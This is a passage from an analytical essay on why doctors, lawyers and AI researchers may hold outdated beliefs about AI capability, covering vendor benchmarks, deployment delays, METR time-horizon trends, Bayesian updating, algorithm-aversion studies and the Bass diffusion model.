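Buyers mostly see what the seller shows them. Alexi, whose legal research product took part in that comparison, advertised that it had come "at or near the top" in every category, with an accuracy of 80% against 71% for human lawyers. Vals AI's *Alexi* (2025) gives the same figures but adds that 80% was the average for all the participants. ChatGPT also scored 80%, which would matter to a law firm choosing between the two. Thomson Reuters, which sells the legal assistant CoCounsel, offers small firms what it calls an objective comparison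 of its own product with rivals and general models. That comparison, in Ju's *Redline comparison for AI legal research at small US law firms*, starts from "Fiduciary-Grade AI", a standard that Thomson Reuters itself defined and trademarked.

Sellers of legal AI tools can stay out of the independent tests that buyers look for. LawNext's *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First-of-Its-Kind Benchmark Study* (2025) reports that LexisNexis, one of the largest legal publishers, withdrew from all but one of its tasks in Vals AI's first study after the study's report was written. Neither Thomson Reuters nor LexisNexis opted in to Vals AI's later study of legal research, and vLex, another large research platform, withdrew before publication, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025).

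Physicians who want better evidence have to wait for it. In its 2026 survey, the American Medical Association asked 422 physicians which kinds of evidence they look for before using an AI tool, and let them choose two. Half chose peer-reviewed literature and 40% chose American clinical trials. These are sensible standards, but if a trial takes two years to run and publish, the vendor may have changed the model several times before the results appear.

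After an organization buys a product, its technical staff decide which functions to turn on and which records the AI can read. Doctors may then get a few buttons instead of a model they can question freely. In the same survey, 39% of physicians wanted training in a live sandbox, a separate copy of a system in which they could experiment. Without one, doctors can't easily try the AI on difficult old cases whose outcomes they already know, which is perhaps the most informative test.

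Employers also restrict what staff may use the product for, often because of liability and confidentiality rules. A hospital that allows AI for notes but not for diagnosis gives its doctors no experience of AI diagnosis. They could try a public chatbot instead, but 71% of physicians had concerns about patient privacy when using AI tools from outside their institution, compared with 42% for the institution's own tools.

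### A warning from before chatbots

Hospitals had trouble judging vendors' AI before ChatGPT. Epic, whose software holds the medical records of much of the American population, sold a model that estimated each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of hospitals used it. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent check covering about 38,000 hospital stays. They measured how often the model gave a higher risk score to a patient who had sepsis than to one who did not. Guessing at random would give 50%. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, and the researchers found 63%. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, yet raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients.

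A doctor who spent years dismissing those alerts had good reason to distrust the tool. But it was not a language model, so its failures are almost no evidence of what a language model can do with a list of symptoms. If doctors think of both as "AI", a bad experience with one vendor's product could lower their opinion of a technology they have never tried. Hospital managers who relied on Epic's figures when they chose the model may have made the opposite mistake and thought too highly of AI.

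### How much a delay hides

The cost of using old AI depends on how quickly AI improves. Suppose that some measure of ability doubles every *d* months, and that the tool in a professional's hands is *L* months behind the frontier. The tool has missed *L/d* doublings, so its share of current ability is

2^(−L/d).

If ability doubles every 7 months, a tool that is 12 months behind has 2^(−12/7), or about 30%, of the ability of the best current tools. If ability doubles every 4 months, the tool has missed three doublings, and the share falls to 12.5%.

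| Doubling time | 6 months behind | 12 months behind | 24 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 55% | 30% | 9% |
| 4 months | 35% | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| 3 months | 25% | 6% | 0.4% |

When delays add up, the shares of ability they leave multiply. For example, a vendor might take two months to adopt a new model, a hospital six months to approve the new version, and its technical staff another four to set it up. If ability doubles every four months, these steps leave 71%, 35% and 50% of ability, and 0.71 × 0.35 × 0.50 is again about 12.5%, even though none of the steps is especially slow.

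The doubling times come from the evaluator METR. The Forecasting Research Institute put METR's forecasting question about software tasks to its panel. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR paid skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and recorded how long they took. METR then ran each AI model six times on every task and fitted a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the human time rises. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. METR expects a model with a two-hour horizon to succeed half the time on tasks that take a person two hours.

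The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, though people often take it to be how long an AI can work alone. AI agents usually finish the tasks several times faster than people do. A 50% success rate can include some tasks that an AI always completes and others that it always fails. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

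METR's estimate of the doubling time depends on the starting year. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024, close to the table's 7, 4 and 3 months. On the same set of tasks, METR put the time horizon at about 5 minutes for GPT-4o and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released 18 months later, in November 2025. That increase matches a doubling time of 3 months. A person who formed an opinion on GPT-4o and kept it until then was judging AI by a model that could handle less than 2% of the task length that the newer one could.

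A constant delay doesn't by itself produce a false belief. If a hospital's tool is always one year behind the frontier, its doctors still see it improve as quickly as the frontier does. A doctor who knew the size of the delay could roughly estimate where the frontier was, but not if the model's version was hidden. A person who tried a chatbot once in 2024 is in a worse position, because their impression gets a month more out of date every month.

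### How far to trust the arithmetic

Software tasks are only an example, because nobody has measured doubling times this way for most professional work. METR found similar exponential trends in some other fields, but with very different time horizons. It also warns that its tasks are much cleaner than ordinary jobs, with clear instructions and results that a computer can score. The professionals it timed were new to each project, so people who know a project well may take less time.

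The percentages also describe task length, not difficulty or usefulness. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If a doctor only wants AI to do tasks that take her ten minutes, models with horizons of two hours and 16 hours may look much alike to her, and a year's delay might make very little difference.

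In METR's data, the doubling time is more reliable than the time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, including failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The formula uses only the doubling time, so it avoids most of this problem.

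A larger worry is that the trend may not describe real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's measure with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. For 1 September 2026, an extrapolation from benchmark scores put the horizon at 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this was 133 times OpenAI's estimate for tasks inside the company, which implies about 12 minutes. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated horizon. Naam had little data from Anthropic, and requests from real colleagues, unlike test tasks, may be vague or impossible. But if ability on ordinary work doubles only once a year, a year-old tool still shows half of current ability, and the case for blaming old tools is much weaker.

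### What doctors use

The American Medical Association's survey is a good source on how much AI doctors encounter at work, but people often misquote its main figure. The AMA's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, says that 81% of physicians use AI in their practices. The survey report defines the 81% as "any awareness or use", which includes the 9% who did not know what their practice offered. The 2023 figure of 38% counted only users, so use did increase, but the claim that it more than doubled overstates the increase.

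Physicians used AI for an average of 2.3 of the 17 purposes listed, up from 1.1 in 2023. Most of these uses involve summaries or paperwork. The most common is summarizing research, and the share of physicians using AI for this has tripled since 2024, from 13%. Physicians also used AI for discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes (30%) and to summarize patients' charts (28%). The share using it for help with diagnosis has risen only from 12% to 17% since 2024.

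Outside work, 77% of physicians used AI at least once a week, but the question counted customer service chatbots and AI summaries in internet searches. So a typical physician encounters AI often, mainly as a tool for writing summaries at work and searching at home. This is to be expected if Karpathy is right, and it fits the doctor who thinks of AI as a good typist.

The survey's other results fit this view less well. Physicians expected AI to bring the greatest benefits in work efficiency and diagnostic ability, even though few of them used it for diagnosis. Their expectations evidently go beyond the tools they have used. The survey did not establish which models they used or how well they thought AI could perform particular tasks, so it can't show whether users of older tools have more outdated beliefs.

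### Legal products against ChatGPT

If vendor-supplied tools make AI look less capable than it is, they should perform worse than general models on the same work. In a direct test in July 2025, Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI products, put 200 questions on American law to ChatGPT and three legal research products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage). Large law firms supplied the questions and the correct answers. Lawyers from another firm answered the same questions and could use any research tool except generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians marked each answer without knowing who or what had produced it.

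The legal products were between 78% and 81% accurate, ChatGPT 80% and the lawyers 71%. Accuracy made up half of the overall score, the quality of the cited sources 40% and presentation 10%. The legal products scored six points higher than ChatGPT on sources, which is worth 2.4 points overall and gave them a slight lead. The average score was 14 points lower on questions that involved the laws of more than one state or court system, but ChatGPT did as well on these as on the others.

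A lawyer who used one of these products in July 2025 therefore saw about as much of AI's ability in legal research as a ChatGPT user did. Her tool may also have been better for her work, since lawyers need sources they can check and cite. This is evidence against the idea that professional products inevitably lag behind general ones.

The Vals AI study is weaker evidence about the products that most lawyers use, because the three largest research platforms were missing and vendors who expect to do badly have a reason to stay away. Vals AI also had a commercial relationship with at least one of the participants. It submitted each question as a single request with no follow-up, which is unlike how lawyers do research and may have hidden differences between the tools. None of the legal products had yet added Deep Research, which lets a model search and read for much longer before answering.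 Vals AI expected the feature to narrow ChatGPT's disadvantage on sources. The results are also 17 months old, which is more than four doublings at a doubling time of 4 months.

Specialist products once had a much clearer advantage over general chatbots. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* covers legal research tools that use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search a database for relevant documents and then write an answer based on them. Some vendors promised that their tools were free of hallucinations, meaning invented facts or cases, but researchers found hallucinations in at least one answer out of six. The same researchers had earlier found that general chatbots hallucinated on 58% to 82% of legal questions. The questions may have differed, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a lawyer using a professional product at that time was probably seeing better legal AI than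 a colleague using a chatbot.

Vendors may also be able to keep up by training models themselves. In *Thomson Reuters Built Its Own AI Model*, Hron and Schwarz (2026) announced in July that, on legal and general tests, the company's new model was competitive with the strongest frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.8, and ahead of GPT-5.5. Both work for the company, so this is a seller's account of its own product. Their opening comparison also leaves out Fable, which Anthropic had released by June, and the model was not due to reach customers until later that summer. Even so, if the results hold up for lawyers' everyday work, this vendor's tools would lag the frontier by a few months at most.

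### When better access is not enough

Some specialists would be unimpressed even by the newest models, and with good reason. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. A judge or a senior partner, whose work consists largely of weighing arguments, may find the latest model disappointing at the work that matters most to them, even if they pay for it. By the same reasoning, a programmer who has watched a model rebuild a large program may expect too much of it in law.

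The technology analyst Benedict Evans doubts that the gap between what AI can do and what people do with it is a problem of access. In *How will OpenAI compete?*, he interprets OpenAI's phrase "capability gap" as a way to avoid admitting a lack of product-market fit, meaning a product that enough people have a real use for. He thinks ChatGPT hasn't changed the life of someone who uses it a couple of times a week and can't think of anything to do with it on an average day. Slashdot's *OpenAI Has No Moat, No Tech Edge, No Lock-in* reports his figure that 80% of ChatGPT's users sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, an average of under three a day.

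Evans is writing about the general public, and his explanation fits doctors less well. Nearly 60% of physicians in the American Medical Association's survey were enthusiastic about AI for documentation, but only 28% had it in their practice. Many have a use in mind but no tool for it, which suggests that the steps between the laboratory and the user are slowing adoption.

OpenAI's plans may help to show whether old models limit how much the public uses AI. Evans says the company is turning to advertising partly so that it can afford to give its newest and most expensive models to people who don't pay. If those people start using ChatGPT much more, old models were a large part of what held them back. If they keep using it twice a week, Evans is probably right that they have little use for it.

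## The view that specialists discount evidence about their own work

Better tools would not help much if professionals dismissed the results. Some critics think professionals do this whenever the evidence bears on their own skill, status or income. A radiologist might readily accept that AI can prepare a tax return, and a tax advisor might readily accept that it can read an X-ray, while each finds reasons to doubt the evidence about their own job.

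This view holds that specialists change their minds less in response to studies of AI in their own field than to studies of AI in other fields, and without good reason. A tax advisor who responds equally little to every study of AI, whether in medicine, law or tax, is cautious in general, not biased about her own field. Some difference is to be expected even from a fair-minded advisor, since she knows more about tax than about medicine.

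### Why a professional might resist

Motivated reasoning means holding unwelcome evidence to a higher standard than welcome evidence. A lawyer who reads that a chatbot invented a court case may believe it at once. When she reads that a chatbot beat lawyers at legal research, she may ask who paid for the study and how many questions it used. Those are good questions, but she didn't ask them about the first report.

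A threat to professional identity can affect how specialists treat evidence even when they have no money at stake. A surgeon who retires next year has little income to lose, but he may hate the idea that a machine could match his thirty years of training. He might avoid the subject rather than argue about it.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to give up on a machine after seeing it make a mistake that one would forgive in a person. Slow belief revision is a more general tendency, found on many subjects, to change one's mind less than the evidence warrants.

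Motivated reasoning and injured pride should make a lawyer slower to update about legal AI than about medical AI. Algorithm aversion and slow belief revision would slow her updating about both, so they could help explain why a profession lags, but not why its members would discount evidence about their own work in particular.

Survey evidence does not fit the simplest form of the claim, that professionals deny that AI threatens them. *What is Work For?* (2026) reports that 40% of white-collar workers thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would replace their job within ten years, compared with 29% of manual and service workers. People who work mainly for status, who should be most sensitive to a threat to identity, worried a good deal about their own jobs and less about AI's effects on society. However, someone who expects the AI of 2035 to take her job may still underrate today's AI.

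The virologists expected far more beginners to succeed in the laboratory trial than did. Pride doesn't explain these forecasts either, because people protective of a hard-won skill would probably insist that beginners can't do the work.

### How an honest skeptic reaches 13%

Suppose that a lawyer gives a 10% chance to the claim that AI can draft a sound contract. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, is easiest to apply with odds:

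new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. The lawyer writes a request based on a real deal, gives it to an AI and gets back a sound contract. She thinks this had an 80% chance of happening if the claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false, so the result is four times as likely if the claim is true. Multiplying her odds by four gives 4 to 9, which is a probability of 4/13, or about 31%.

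Now suppose she sees the same contract in a vendor's presentation instead, and believes the vendor tried many requests and chose the best result. She estimates that such a vendor would have a good contract to show 91% of the time if the claim is true and 70% of the time if it is false. The ratio is only 1.3, so her odds become 1.3 to 9, a probability of about 13%.

The lawyer is reasonable in barely changing her estimate after seeing an excellent contract, provided she is right about how the vendor chose it, though the vendor may think her impossible to persuade. Two independent pieces of evidence as strong as her own test would raise her estimate from 10% to 64%. She would need nine hand-picked demonstrations to get past 50%, even if they were all independent. A lawyer could therefore reasonably remain skeptical after years of sales presentations.

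A second lawyer might trust the demonstration completely but dislike what it implies. She should multiply her odds by 4, but she gives the evidence only 19% of its proper weight. The weight is an exponent, so she multiplies her odds by 4 to the power of 0.19, or about 1.3. She also ends up at 13%, and a survey that records only the two lawyers' answers can't distinguish them.

A researcher could tell the two lawyers apart by letting them choose the test. The one who distrusted the vendor should then move to 31%, while the one who disliked the conclusion would still move less. The researcher could also show both lawyers a vendor's demonstration of AI in accounting and see whether either is easier to convince about accounting than about law. A plain opinion survey does neither, though some researchers have given professionals new information about their own jobs and measured the effect, as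 *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) does with German tax advisors.

Distrust can be motivated too. The ratio of 1.3 is the lawyer's own guess about how the vendor behaves. If she suspects cherry-picking in every sales presentation but never in a colleague's collection of chatbot blunders, her conclusion will be biased even though her arithmetic is correct.

### Radiologists and AI advice

The best measurement of how much weight specialists give AI comes from radiology. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists read old chest X-rays. Some worked for teleradiology companies, which were paid for their time, and the rest came from a Vietnamese hospital group. They read some X-rays with an AI's estimate of the probability of each of several conditions, some with the patient's clinical history, some with both, and some with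 neither. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers took the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer. The AI was an image classifier, not a language model.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its estimates did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the estimates did narrow the gap between the radiologists' own estimates and the AI's by 18%, so they were not ignoring the AI. The AI's estimates improved the radiologists' accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and reduced their accuracy when it was unsure, and the two effects roughly canceled out. Clinical history, which the AI lacked, did improve the radiologists' accuracy.

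Agarwal and colleagues then estimated how radiologists combined the two sources, using a version of the odds formula with a weight on each:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(radiologist's own odds)

Someone who reasons perfectly would give full weight, 1, to both the AI's evidence (*b*) and their own assessment (*d*). The estimates were 0.26 for *b* and 0.88 for *d*. Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 20% chance of some condition, and the AI's prediction is four times as likely if the condition is present as if it is absent. If the AI's evidence were independent of her own, she should move to 50%. With the estimated weights, she moves to about 30%. She treats evidence that should multiply the odds by 4 as if it should multiply them by about 1.4.

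In a closing survey, only 16% of the radiologists rated the AI as inaccurate, and only 13% thought it unlikely to help in practice. A bonus for accuracy, which should discourage wishful thinking, made no significant difference. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly about the AI or reasoned well from a mistaken idea of how it works.

Injured pride could explain why radiologists gave the AI too little weight, but not why they treated it as an independent second opinion when its predictions came from the same X-ray they were reading. If a radiologist and the AI both respond to the same shadow, the AI's agreement adds less than a colleague's separate evidence would. Because of this error, uncertain AI predictions sometimes pulled radiologists away from a better answer of their own, which is hard to explain as defending their status. Agarwal and colleagues also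 considered whether fear of lawsuits might make radiologists willing to add a diagnosis on the AI's advice but unwilling to drop one. The data did not fit this explanation, because radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that nothing was wrong.

These results concern how radiologists used advice on single patients. A radiologist could have an accurate view of what AI can do in general and still use it poorly on a particular X-ray. The experiment also had no comparison group from outside radiology, so it can't show whether radiologists discount AI more in their own field than other people would.

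### Beliefs that stay put

People also update slowly about AI when no profession is at stake. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalyzed an experiment in which 240 people each made 30 decisions with an AI's help, on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each decision, participants learned whether the AI had been right and then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of the 7,200 trials, the rating did not change.

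Overall, the reports moved about half as far as an ideal reasoner's would have (a slope of 0.494, where 1 is ideal). Among the reports that moved, the slope was 0.949. People may therefore mostly stay where they are and occasionally make a full-sized change, rather than inch towards the truth as is usually assumed. But Biswas and colleagues warn against concluding that people learn almost perfectly once they start, because the second slope leaves out every trial in which someone failed to move.

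Some of the unchanged reports were probably reasonable. The researchers' benchmark treats a person's starting belief as if it rested on a number of earlier observations, often ten. With ten, someone who starts at 70% has in effect seen seven successes in ten tries. One more success makes it eight in eleven, or 73%, and one failure makes it seven in eleven, or 64%. A person who answers in multiples of ten should therefore still report 70% after the success. People were more likely to change their report when the AI's result was further from what they had expected, which fits this explanation but would also fit people who pay attention only to surprises. As Biswas and colleagues acknowledge, the data can't show whether a belief stayed the same or changed too little to alter the reported number.

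The same problem affects surveys of professionals. A doctor who rates AI's diagnostic ability as "moderate" two years running may have ignored all the evidence that appeared in between, or she may have moved most of the way to "high".

Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, studied advice from an AI whose accuracy people did not know. (DGP stands for "data-generating process", here the process behind the AI's recommendations.) They showed 377 Americans photographs of faces and asked for the probability that each person was over 21. An AI then gave its recommendation, "more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21", and participants could revise their estimates. Roughly half of the participants had information about the AI's accuracy and training, and the rest had none.

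Across 60,252 pairs of answers, people moved towards the recommendation by an average of seven percentage points. People who were already nearly certain hardly moved when the AI agreed with them, which is sensible, but when it disagreed they moved more than people who had started out unsure. Standard models of belief revision predict the reverse, because it should take very strong evidence to shift someone who is almost sure. The pattern was the same whether or not people had information about the AI.

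Kovach and colleagues' experiment counts against the idea that confident people stick to their answers when a machine contradicts them. However, the participants were guessing strangers' ages, which is not specialist work, and some of the near-certain answers may have been careless ones that people were happy to correct. The experiment suggests that if specialists do stick to their answers, the cause is something about their expertise or their stake in the answer, and not confidence alone.

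### After a mistake

The best-known evidence that people treat machines unfairly is the research on algorithm aversion. In one of the five studies in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), 361 people acted as business school admissions officers. They predicted how well real students had done, and a statistical model made predictions from the same data. Some participants first watched the model make 15 predictions and saw the correct answers, some made 15 predictions of their own, some did both and some did neither. All of them then chose whether to be paid for their own predictions or the model's, at a dollar for each one that came close enough.

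In five studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, a model was more accurate than people. But participants who had watched the model perform were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had seen it do better than a human. The researchers concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

Others have since narrowed this result. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm appreciation* that people often prefer advice from an algorithm to advice from a person. They also objected that others cite the 2015 paper as evidence of how often people use algorithms in general, when it is about what happens after people see one err. A meta-analysis of 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants, described in National Law Review's *Why Our Minds Sometimes Say No*, tries to reconcile the two findings. It found that people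 prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and see no need to treat each case individually, and otherwise prefer the human. Doctors and lawyers tend to think their cases do need individual treatment, so they may resist AI even when they admit it is capable.

*People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, by Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, reports four experiments, one of them with a large language model. Obvious mistakes put people off far more than mistakes that were equally wrong but harder to notice. In two of the experiments, people similarly avoided a human who had made a blatant mistake. If that is right, much of what looks like prejudice against machines is a general dislike of advisers who get easy things wrong.

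Avoiding advisers who make simple mistakes is usually wise. A junior lawyer who misspells the client's name has probably been careless with the hard clauses too. Simple mistakes are weaker evidence about a chatbot, which can fail at a question a child could answer and then solve a difficult problem. A specialist who judges AI as she would judge a trainee may therefore underrate it even if she has no bias against machines.

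### Judging work without knowing who did it

Researchers can hide the source of a piece of work to see whether specialists dislike the work or the idea that AI did it. *MedCaseAgent* (2026) reports a blind test that developers ran on their own system for writing medical case reports. Thirty-two clinicians with at least five years' experience of reviewing case reports each compared five pairs, with one report in each pair written by the AI and the other taken from a published article. They chose the AI's report as the stronger one more often.

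The specialists also tried to identify which report in each of five pairs the AI had written. Of the 32, 26 were right at most three times, exactly the number expected from random guessing. The developers were testing their own product, and writing up a case is a small part of a clinician's job. Still, the test shows that experienced specialists can rate AI's work highly when nothing prompts them to defend their own.

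People judge a text differently when they are told whether a human or an AI wrote it. *LLM or Human?* (2026) summarizes experiments in which participants preferred AI-written answers until they learned where the answers came from, and others in which identical texts did better with the label "Human" than with the label "AI", a difference that the quality of the text can't explain. In 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, disclosing the use of AI consistently reduced trust. But the label may be informative, since a reader who knows that chatbots sometimes invent facts has a reason to trust an unchecked AI text less. Most of these participants were not judging work from their own profession, so the results show a general reaction to AI, which specialists may share.

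### AI researchers and their own jobs

Machine-learning researchers know more about AI than doctors or lawyers do, and they too have expected their own work to be among the last to be automated. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Some of them estimated when machines would be able to do four occupations better and more cheaply than people. They put AI researcher last, after truck driver, retail salesperson and surgeon. When asked to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, they most often chose one in computing or mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77) and healthcare (56).

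Recent evidence counts against this ranking. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that AI research may well be automated before most other work, because it happens on computers, has many clear measures of success and is the work that AI companies understand best. Between March and August 2026, the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI carried out by itself, with only broad human oversight, grew from 1% to 26%. AI has not taken over the whole job, and GPT-6 still failed some debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

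Self-regard is only one possible reason for the ranking. The researchers expected machines to do every *task* better than people by 2047, but every *occupation* only by 2116, although the two ought to happen at about the same time. Their dates for surgeons and AI researchers both fell after 2047, which contradicts their forecast for tasks. When asked about whole jobs, people seem to give late dates for any job they find impressive.

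The researchers also quickly changed this estimate. Among those the survey asked for a date, the typical forecast for automating the job of AI researcher was about 22 years earlier in 2023 than in 2022, compared with six years earlier for surgeon and almost no change for truck driver. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. If the researchers had been protecting their own status, they were doing so much less a year later.

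AI researchers have even been wrong about what AI could already do. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander compared the 2016 and 2022 rounds of the survey with what AI had achieved. The 2016 group did well. The 2022 group, answering the same questions, expected AI to play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, but according to the judges it had reached that level in 2019. They expected it to write simple sorting programs in 2025, but it had done so in 2021. About three months after the 2022 survey closed, ChatGPT met five more milestones that the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

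Alexander suspects that people pick a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as "about five years", and give the same answer whenever anyone asks. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical forecast moved three years later. This is a crude form of slow updating, and the forecasters had no reason to protect poker players. It suggests that a specialist can give an outdated answer because she has never worked out a current one.

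*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more doubtful than staff at the leading companies that it would lead to explosive growth. Company staff can see unreleased models, which may make them better informed, but they also profit if investors expect rapid growth. Having a stake in the answer can lead people to overestimate AI as well as underestimate it.

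### Age and seniority

Grace and colleagues found no significant effect of time in the field or number of citations on when researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task. This doesn't support the common claim that a profession changes its mind only when its older members retire. But the groups they compared had only 36 to 65 people each, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference. Respondents with a first degree from Asia expected machines to reach that point about 11 years sooner than everyone else, so where people studied seems to matter more than how long ago.

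Neither experience nor accuracy without the AI reliably predicted which radiologists would benefit from it. Later work that Agarwal and colleagues cite found that radiologists who better judged their own accuracy gained more. This makes sense, because radiologists can't decide when to defer to the AI without knowing how often they are wrong themselves.

Expertise, as opposed to age, may still matter. Dietvorst and colleagues mention a 1986 experiment in which people who knew more about a subject relied less on a formula's forecasts and did worse as a result. But Müller-Trede and colleagues found that giving participants more expertise made them less likely to abandon an algorithm after a blatant mistake. Neither result comes from professionals judging AI at their own jobs, and none of these studies followed the same people over a career. A hospital trying to identify which doctors will use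 AI well should probably ask them how often their diagnoses are wrong, and check the answers, before considering their ages.

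## The view that professional institutions slow the spread

A hospital that knew which doctors would use AI well would still have to buy a system, connect it to its records and decide who is responsible for its mistakes. Researchers who study diffusion, the spread of a new product or practice through a group over time, expect these steps to take years. They see a lag as normal for any innovation, and attribute much of it to contracts, rules and fees that no single doctor or lawyer can change. A profession could therefore be slow to use AI even if most of its members were well informed about it.

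### Five stages and five attributes

For his book *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), the American sociologist Everett Rogers drew on more than 500 studies of how farmers, doctors and others took up new practices. Later editions divide a person's decision into five stages. For example, a lawyer first learns that AI can draft contracts and roughly how it does so (knowledge). She then looks for details and forms an opinion (persuasion), and adopts or rejects it (decision). If she adopts it, she uses it on real contracts and finds out which clauses it gets wrong (implementation). Finally, she looks for reassurance that she chose well, and may give it up if she hears enough against it (confirmation).

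Belief lag occurs mostly in the first two stages and use lag in the next two, but the stages affect each other. If a firm forbids the tool, a professional there can't reach implementation, the stage where she would have learned the most.

Rogers also considered who decides whether to adopt an innovation. Sometimes each person chooses alone, sometimes a group chooses together, and sometimes a person in authority chooses for everyone. The last is increasingly common for doctors. The AMA's *Opportunities & Tensions* (2025) reports that 65% of physicians had no direct influence over technology decisions in their practice in 2024, up from 52% a year earlier.

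According to Rogers, how fast an innovation spreads depends on how people see five of its attributes. The first is its relative advantage over what they do now. AI can draft a contract in minutes, but the lawyer has to check it, so the advantage is large for a routine confidentiality agreement and perhaps small for a complicated merger. The second is compatibility, or how well it fits existing values and habits. Lawyers have to keep their clients' secrets and stand behind what they sign, and a chatbot that runs on another company's computers fits badly with both. The third is complexity, or how hard it is to understand and use. AI is easy to use, since anyone can type a request, but it takes skill to know when the answer is wrong.

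Trialability is how easily people can test an innovation before committing to it. A lawyer can try a public chatbot in a minute with an invented contract, but not with a client's real one. The last attribute, observability, is how easily people can see the results. A lawyer can see at once that a draft reads well, but a bad clause may do no harm until the parties have a dispute five years later. Colleagues' successes may also be hard to see. The 59% of fee earners who admitted in the small British survey to using unapproved tools for client work had good reason not to tell the rest of the office how well it went.

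So the same technology does well on Rogers's attributes as something to play with at home and badly as something to use for clients.

### The Bass model

In 1969 Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, expressed the spread of a new product in a single formula. The chance per year that someone who has not yet adopted it will do so is

p + qF

where F is the share of the group who already have. The first term, p, covers influences from outside the group, such as advertising. The second, qF, covers imitation, and it grows as more people adopt. Averaged over many products, p is about 0.03 and q about 0.38 per year. At the start, then, each person has a 3% chance per year of adopting, and once half the group has adopted, each remaining person has a 22% chance (0.03 + 0.38 × 0.5).

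The rate of new adoption is this chance multiplied by the share of people who are left, or (p + qF)(1 − F). It rises while imitation gathers strength and falls when few people remain. The peak comes after

ln(q/p) ÷ (p + q) = ln(12.67) ÷ 0.41 ≈ 6.2 years,

when 46% of the group has adopted. About 4% have adopted after one year, 15% after three and 81% after ten.

Doctors' use of AI has followed this curve fairly closely since 2023, rising from 38% that year to 72% in 2026. Starting from 38%, the formula gives 49% for 2024 and about 69% for 2026. The AMA first reported 66% for 2024, but TechTarget's *Data privacy, AI safety assurances key to physician adoption of AI*, an account of the 2026 survey, gives 48%. Texas attorneys were quicker, going from 30% to 62% in two years, compared with the formula's 52%. These comparisons don't test the model properly, because the model's average values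 come mostly from household goods and the AMA's count includes kinds of AI much older than ChatGPT. But a profession that takes several years to adopt AI isn't unusually stubborn.

The formula also treats the product as fixed. A washing machine that a neighbor bought three years ago is much like the ones in the shops today, so the neighbor's opinion is still useful. AI companies replace their models several times a year. Between April and September 2026, OpenAI's best public model went from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra. At the peak of an average Bass curve, 76% of adopters so far had started more than a year earlier, and 54% more than two years earlier. If they tell their colleagues what they thought of AI when they first tried it, most of that advice will be about models that have since been replaced.

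Adopters who kept using AI will have seen it improve, unless their tool stayed on an old model, but people who tried it and gave up won't have. The formula can only count the people who gave up as yet to adopt, though they may be telling colleagues that AI doesn't work.

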